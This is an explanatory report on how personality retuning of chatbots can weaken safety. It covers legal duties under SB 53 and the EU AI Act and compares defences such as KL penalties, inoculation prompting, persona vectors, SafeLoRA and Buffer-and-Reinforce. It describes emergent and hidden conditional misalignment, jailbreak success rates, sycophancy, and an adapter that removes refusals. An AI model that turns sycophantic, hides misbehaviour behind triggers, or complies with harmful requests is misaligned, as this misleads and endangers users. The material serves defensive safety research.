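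SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies. A company could therefore set criteria that a change of tone would never meet. Even if a retune did qualify, the required risk assessments wouldn't cover most of the harm personality training can do. They address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. Weakened refusals might matter in the weapons category, but sycophancy and emotional reliance wouldn't fall under any of the three.

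A small company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model appears to fall entirely outside California's SB 53, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power in training to meet the law's threshold. Developers covered by the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

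A separate California law may apply to smaller developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish documentation about its training data, and do so again after a "substantial modification". A personality retune might count as one, but this requirement does not include testing the model.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its guidelines, the European Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is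 a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for others.

Personality training comes nowhere near either limit. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per weight for each token of data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, enough for thousands of conversations, would take

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

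The lower limit is about 3.3 × 10²², or roughly 8,000 times as much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will create no new duties. A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its changes and new training data. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

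The rule is different when a company retunes its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that later fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties continue, including keeping its documentation up to date. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, test it with adversarial prompts and report serious incidents. The Commission's FAQ doesn't require providers to compare each retuned model with the previous version, and it doesn't mention sycophancy or emotional dependence.

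A large developer that makes its own chatbot warmer has some continuing duties, mostly about severe risks. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand conversations to make it a friendly companion would normally have no duty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

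## Ways to change personality and keep safety

Developers can protect a model's safety before, during or after personality training, or they can leave the weights alone and change the style by other means. Clean data, refusals mixed into that data, and a KL penalty are the simplest measures and have the widest support. Newer methods have larger reported gains, but these come mostly from their inventors' own experiments on maths, advice or classification. Some of the methods that other teams have retested failed in ways the first tests missed. Most methods can also hold back the new personality, because they keep the model close to its old behaviour.

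### Preparing the data

The first step is to filter the personality training data. The replies to remove are usually ones that endorse a false belief or a risky plan, which a filter for dangerous topics would miss. A person or a language model needs to compare each rewritten reply with the original and check that the facts and the decision to help or refuse haven't changed.

Removing bad examples from training data is safer than diluting them with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, all contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer to standard test questions, but it sometimes did when the same questions had a nautical theme. For example, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on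 a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. If a dataset for training warmth endorsed bad decisions only when users were grieving, the model might develop a similar weakness that a general safety test would probably miss.

The developer can also add refusals written in the new voice. Pang and colleagues used 240 jailbreak prompts to do this for their safe character. When asked how to force employees to sign illegal contracts, a model without the character description refused and cited labour law and its penalties. With the description, it also cited professional ethics and respect for human dignity.

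Adding safety examples can work well when the rest of the data is clean. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 school maths problems, after which 33.0% of its replies to harmful requests were harmful. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 7.9% and hardly changed maths accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' role-play experiments, the same technique raised Llama's refusal rate by only under 4 points. Refusals in the character's own voice might have worked better, but neither team compared them with ordinary refusals.

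### Choosing the training objective

The same data can have different effects depending on what training rewards. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives, using the same LoRA settings for each:

| Objective | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reproduce the example answer |
| DPO | Make the good answer more likely relative to a bad one |
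| ORPO | Reproduce the good answer and also prefer it to a bad one |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Reproduce the answer after a marker that labels it safe or unsafe |
| Inoculation prompting | Reproduce the answer, with half the prompts also asking for a named fault |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Reproduce the answer while staying close to the original model |

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) is the least familiar of these. For a prompt x with good answer y⁺ and bad answer y⁻, the version they used minimises

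−log p(y⁺|x) − λ log σ( log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning. The second gets smaller as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

The models trained on maths, engineering, legal or cybersecurity questions, and the researchers then tried five kinds of jailbreak on them. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, attack success rates were similar across the training objectives. The rates diverged at around 200,000 tokens, where the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO became the easiest to attack. A personality dataset can be that large. If the 3,667 replies in the Oxford warmth experiment averaged 200 tokens each, one pass through them would come to more than 700,000 tokens.

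After training on 800,000 tokens of maths, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 60.0% with ORPO and 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% of the time with inoculation prompting. Few developers would accept a 13.5-point loss in accuracy to lower the attack success rate by 0.6 points.

The recommended methods look less effective when results are averaged across all training budgets. On maths, the average attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for the KL penalty. Vennemeyer and colleagues credit inoculation prompting and the KL penalty with limiting the damage, but both did worse here than supervised fine-tuning. On the other three tasks, all six averages fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

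The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because ORPO and DPO used unsafe replies as the bad answers, which provided safety information that supervised fine-tuning lacked. This can't fully explain ORPO's result, since DPO used the same information and the model still became about as vulnerable as with supervised fine-tuning.

None of the four tasks involved personality, but the researchers measured unintended personality change by asking the models whether they agreed with statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. Agreement rose after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but didn't rise significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty. An objective that prevents unwanted personality changes may also prevent wanted ones, which this experiment didn't test.

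Developers who train with a reward instead of example replies make the equivalent choice when they decide what to penalise. Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest persuasion.

### How strong to make a KL penalty

As in SaRFT's formula, λ sets how strongly a KL penalty counts against the ordinary loss. (*Objective Matters* prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward drift and looks like a misprint.)

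Setting λ is a direct trade between safety and learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports a series of runs in which training made a Qwen model give malicious replies:

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Misaligned replies | Accuracy on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

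A more selective penalty worked better. It applied only when the model drifted outside an allowed range along a single trait direction. Misaligned replies fell to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, although results varied considerably between runs. This suggests that developers changing a model's personality could penalise movement towards a trait such as sycophancy and leave the model free to change in other ways.

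An ordinary KL penalty does the most harm to skills that were improbable in the original model. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this with algebra problems in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. The model got 30% to 38% of them right after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with a KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalty did no harm and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 44.6%.

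The original model also gives a low probability to a strong accent or an eccentric character, so the penalty might harm these as it harmed the algebra. The best evidence against this is SaRFT, which applied the penalty only to risky examples and left the quality of the role-play almost unchanged.

### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with an instruction to show the fault found in the data, then removes the instruction before release. For example, if a set of supportive replies contains some flattery, the developer trains on it under a system prompt such as "You flatter the user". The prompt already makes flattery likely, so fitting the replies requires less change to how the model behaves without it.

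An inoculation prompt has to describe the fault, so a developer can't inoculate against a fault they haven't noticed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) compares four prompts on insecure code. A general description of bad behaviour and a specific mention of insecure code both reduced emergent misalignment. An irrelevant prompt didn't, and neither did one worded much like the specific prompt but without its meaning.

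More seriously, inoculation may only hide the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also bring the behaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models were trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning, but didn't disappear.

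*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that uses an invented word in the prompt and has the same weakness. Every cue the researchers tried increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes comparing a model's activations on different prompts to find the ones likely to bring a behaviour back, which could help a developer choose what to test.

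This failure is a particular problem for chatbots because their system prompts often describe their manner. A model inoculated with "You flatter the user" might start flattering again under a product prompt that begins "You encourage the user". Nobody has tested that exact case, but a developer can easily check for it by running the sycophancy tests under every system prompt the product will use.

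Later training on good examples can hide a problem in the same way. OpenAI had reduced a model's measured misalignment to 0% with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. These models could also pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled a coding task.

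### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed persona vectors to track and control traits such as sycophancy. The method is much like the one for building a warmth vector. The model answers the same questions under two opposite system prompts, a judge discards replies that didn't follow the prompt, and the developer builds the vector from the remaining replies.

For monitoring, the developer measures how far the model's average activation, h, points along the vector, v:

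score = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the average activation h is (1, 2) before retuning and (2, 4) afterwards, the score rises from 2.2 to 4.4. The developer could check this score throughout training and stop to investigate when it rises. A higher score is only a warning, so the developer still has to read the replies to see whether the model has become more sycophantic.

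Preventive steering uses the same vector to protect the model during training. The developer adds the unwanted trait to the activations at every training step:

h′ = h + α · v

The developer adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. Because the vector supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change as much in that direction to fit the data. This is the activation version of inoculation prompting.

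Kaczér and colleagues compared it with other defences by training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The table averages their results over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model misbehaved in the subject it had trained on, which is a measure of how well it learned what the data taught:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
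|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| 5% ordinary data mixed in | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected data mixed in | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column matters as much as the first for someone training a personality, because it shows whether a deliberately taught behaviour survives the defence. The KL penalty and preventive steering both prevented wider misalignment well but, unlike mixing in data, they also suppressed much of the trained behaviour.

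The researchers selected the data for the last row by scoring harmless question-and-answer pairs on how much less probable the answer was under misaligned models than under the aligned one. An answer with an average loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.8 under the misaligned ones scores (1.8 − 1.0)/1.0, or 0.8. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made models less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them. The figures in the table come from single runs and measure broad misalignment, not refusals.

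Preventive steering also failed with reinforcement learning. Without steering, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With an "evil" vector added during training, accuracy either didn't improve or fell, to as low as 38.3%.

Early tests of preventive steering checked whether models kept their general knowledge but not whether they still refused. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, filled that gap with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned copies on replies that were sycophantic or made up facts, adding the matching vector at different strengths. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

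| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts, no steering → strongest | 61.0% → 22.0% | 72.3% → 4.4% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, no steering → strongest | 8.2% → 11.9% | 20% → 14% | 48% → 48% |

Steering against made-up facts greatly reduced harmful compliance, although the models still made things up in most replies. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that depended on the test. The largest model's overall HarmBench figure didn't change, but its compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge hardly changed in any of the runs, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the changes in safety.

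Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and didn't report how often the models complied before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the models' original safety the steering restored. Even at full strength, the steering removed only part of the sycophancy, leaving scores between 28% and 76%.

### Correcting the weights afterwards

SafeLoRA works on a model that has already been fine-tuned. It needs the weights of two earlier versions, the pretrained model and the aligned one, and treats the difference between them as the direction of alignment. It then measures how well each LoRA update fits that direction. If the fit is below a threshold, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection, the part that lies along that direction.

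Real updates are large matrices, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose alignment moved a pair of weights from (1, 1) to (4, 5). The alignment direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Personality training then adds (2, −1). The amount of this update that lies along the direction is

2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

so its projection is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is only 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA would replace (2, −1) with (0.24, 0.32) and discard most of what the model had learned there. An update of (2, 2) has a similarity of 0.99, so it would stay as it is.

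The example also shows a weakness in SafeLoRA. An update of (−3, −4) would exactly undo the alignment, but it lies along the same line, so projection doesn't change it. In this simple version, SafeLoRA would keep the update.

Two other teams have tested SafeLoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually made Llama models safer but less accurate, while on Qwen models its effects ranged from improving both safety and accuracy to worsening both. The best result came from training Qwen3-4B on maths, where accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.1% and harmful replies fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. Ham and colleagues found that SafeLoRA greatly reduced harmful replies after training on data that was 10% harmful, but it also lowered accuracy by 9 points in judging the sentiment of film reviews and by 8 in sorting news stories by topic.

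Neither team tested this method on personality changes. Alignment training also gave the original assistant its tone, so projecting updates onto the alignment direction could bring some of that tone back.

Merging with the original model is simpler. The developer takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

W(t) = W_original + t · (W_retuned − W_original)

At t = 0 this is the original model, and at t = 1 it is the retuned one. With LoRA, the developer can just multiply the added matrices by t. In the example above, merging at t = 0.5 turns the update (2, −1) into (1, −0.5). Merging shrinks every change by the same factor, whereas SafeLoRA treats updates differently depending on their direction.

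The developer can test several values of t and, among the models that pass the safety tests, release the one with the strongest personality. Behaviour may not change in proportion to the weights, so halving the update might remove most of the safety loss or hardly any. Neither Ham and colleagues nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues included plain merging in their comparisons, so their results don't show how it performs against SafeLoRA.

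### Training on a temporarily unsafe model

Buffer-and-Reinforce, a method from Ham and colleagues, deliberately makes a model unsafe while it learns. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers first trains two LoRA adapters, sets of matrices that it can add to the model and remove. The buffer adapter makes the model comply with harmful requests. The reinforcing adapter teaches the model to refuse them again while the buffer is still attached.

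The customer's data then trains a third adapter with the buffer attached but frozen. The model already gives harmful answers a high probability, so harmful examples in the data have a low loss and cause little further change. Harmless examples still have something to teach. After training, the company removes the buffer and combines the other two adapters:

W_final = W_original + ½ ( W_user + (I − αQQᵀ) W_reinforce )

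Q holds the directions that the customer's adapter uses. Multiplying the reinforcing adapter by (I − αQQᵀ) removes some of its overlap with those directions, so the added safety interferes less with the new skill.

These are the shares of harmful replies after Llama-3-8B trained on maths problems, with different amounts of harmful data mixed in:

| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | Maths accuracy, clean data |
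|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0% | 75.2% | 80.7% | 70.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 7.9% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 20.0% | 26.6% | 41.6% | 75.1% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 76.0% |

Buffer-and-Reinforce was far better than the other methods when much of the data was harmful. On clean data, which developers normally use to make a chatbot friendlier, the simpler method of mixing in safety examples was just as safe, but Buffer-and-Reinforce had higher maths accuracy.

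The three adapters together required little extra computing. Preparing the first two took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the company can reuse them for every customer.

The formula also halves the customer's adapter, which amounts to merging it with the original model at t = 0.5. The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time, but they didn't test the halving by itself. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the halving. Halving might also weaken a personality more than it weakens a skill such as arithmetic.

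Ham and colleagues tested the method only on maths and classification tasks, using models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. They warn that it may work less well on future models that are harder to jailbreak. The buffer adapter is itself dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could use it to remove the model's refusals.

### Separating refusals from style

Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, tries to make refusals independent of personality, so that a developer can change a model's style freely. He used the system prompt to give three small models shady roles, ordinary jobs, or personality traits such as being "extremely agreeable" or deeply empathetic. He counted how often these changed a model's decision to refuse or comply. Like a count of negative flips, this can reveal changes that the overall refusal rate hides.

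The remedy, trait-invariant safety tuning, trains the model to respond to a request with a trait as it would without one. The best version works on activations. It first finds the four directions in which traits move the model most, then minimises

|( h(x, trait) − h₀(x) ) Uᵀ|² / |h₀(x)|²

Here h₀(x) is the original model's activation for request x with no trait, h(x, trait) is the new model's activation for the same request with that trait, and U contains the four directions. Training uses both harmful and harmless requests because otherwise the model could satisfy the training objective by refusing everything.

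| Model | Harmful requests refused | Decisions changed by traits, harmful requests | Decisions changed by traits, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% → 77.8% | 12.4% → 5.7% | 11.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9% → 97.4% | 9.1% → 4.0% | 21.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 77.0% → 91.8% | 18.1% → 4.7% | 20.3% → 7.7% |

The models kept their general abilities, and the improvement extended to three traits that Cao left out of training. But two of the models refused harmless requests slightly more often.

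The main results don't include a score for how much of the trait survived, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to keep the personality. Traits differ most along the four directions, so holding the model still along them could also make its personality less distinct. A simpler version of the method trains the model to give its no-trait reply even when the prompt asks for a trait, which teaches it to ignore the personality. Cao also set every trait by prompt, so it is unclear whether the tuning would still work after later personality training.

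Pang and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a safe character into the model. On models that were already aligned, this did no better on average than ordinary safety training. Qwen3-4B's attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.5% with the safe character and to 0.9% with ordinary refusals. Qwen2.5-3B's rate fell from 24.1% to 21.9% with the safe character and to 20.6% with ordinary refusals.

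Character training had the advantage on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen3-4B fully answered 66.4% of these after character training, compared with 56.8% after ordinary safety training. A developer who wants a kind and polite assistant might therefore get the personality and some of the safety from the same data. A developer who wants a rude or sinister character would have to write new data and test whether it has the same effect.

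### Leaving the weights alone

A system prompt is easier to undo than training, and it affected accuracy less in the Oxford experiment. But Cao's starting figures, which all come from system prompts, show that a prompt can change up to a fifth of a model's decisions. Prompted personalities also break down more easily under pressure than trained ones.

Prompting's weaker effect is a reason to train safety traits into a model instead. When Pang and colleagues described their safe character in one small model's system prompt, the model's attack success rate fell from 37.2% to 33.0%. Training the character into the weights lowered it to 18.8%.

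Letting users choose a style, as OpenAI does with its presets, avoids imposing one style on everyone. The company can keep a well-tested default and offer the others as prompts or separate adapters. Each preset needs the same tests as a new version, because one may weaken refusals even if the others don't. The people who pick the most flattering style may include those whom flattery harms most, and an average across all users would hide any harm to them.

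Separate filters add protection that retuning the chatbot can't remove. One filter checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and another checks the reply before the user sees it. Each filter is a model with its own weights, so making the chatbot warmer doesn't change the filters.

The chatbot's new style can still affect how well an output filter works. Suppose a retuned model gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests, and the filter misses harmful answers as often as the HarmBench judge does, which is 12% of the time for ordinary replies and 36% for stories. The filter would then let through harmful answers to about 0.7% of harmful requests if the model writes ordinary replies, and 2.2% if it writes stories. A company that releases a storytelling character therefore needs to retest its filters as well as its model.

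Filters also cost money, slow down replies and block some harmless ones. They are least useful against sycophancy, because detecting that a comforting reply endorses a false belief or a bad decision requires knowing the facts and understanding the user's situation.

### Which methods other teams have tested

Few of these methods have been both tested with personality training and evaluated by someone other than their inventors.

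| Method | Tested with personality training? | Results from other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals mixed into the data | Yes, on characters, with a small gain | Large gain on clean maths data, much less on harmful data |
| KL penalty | Yes, on characters | Prevents misalignment but can block learning |
| Inoculation prompting | Only to suppress bad behaviour | Modest gain in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the behaviour can return |
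| Preventive steering | On sycophantic replies | Strong against misalignment, mixed on refusals |
| SafeLoRA | No | Varies by model and task |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | No | No known test |
| Trait-invariant safety tuning | Only with traits set by prompt | No known test |
| Safe-role training | Yes, with one safe character | No known test |

The KL penalty has the strongest record of changing personality while keeping safety. It helped preserve Llama's refusals in role-play training, and Kaczér and colleagues separately confirmed that it limits unintended changes. Its main drawback is that it slows learning, but developers can easily detect this because the character will sound too much like the old assistant.

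Inoculation prompting looked successful until Dubiński and colleagues changed the wording of the test prompts, which shows why independent tests matter. The methods with no outside tests may have similar problems, as may the two remedies designed specifically for personality, SaRFT and Cheung and Yang's low-agreeableness rewriting.

A useful comparison would train the same warm assistant and the same fictional character with each defence, then measure refusals, jailbreaks, sycophancy and the strength of the personality. Without measuring personality strength, a method could score well by undoing the retuning.
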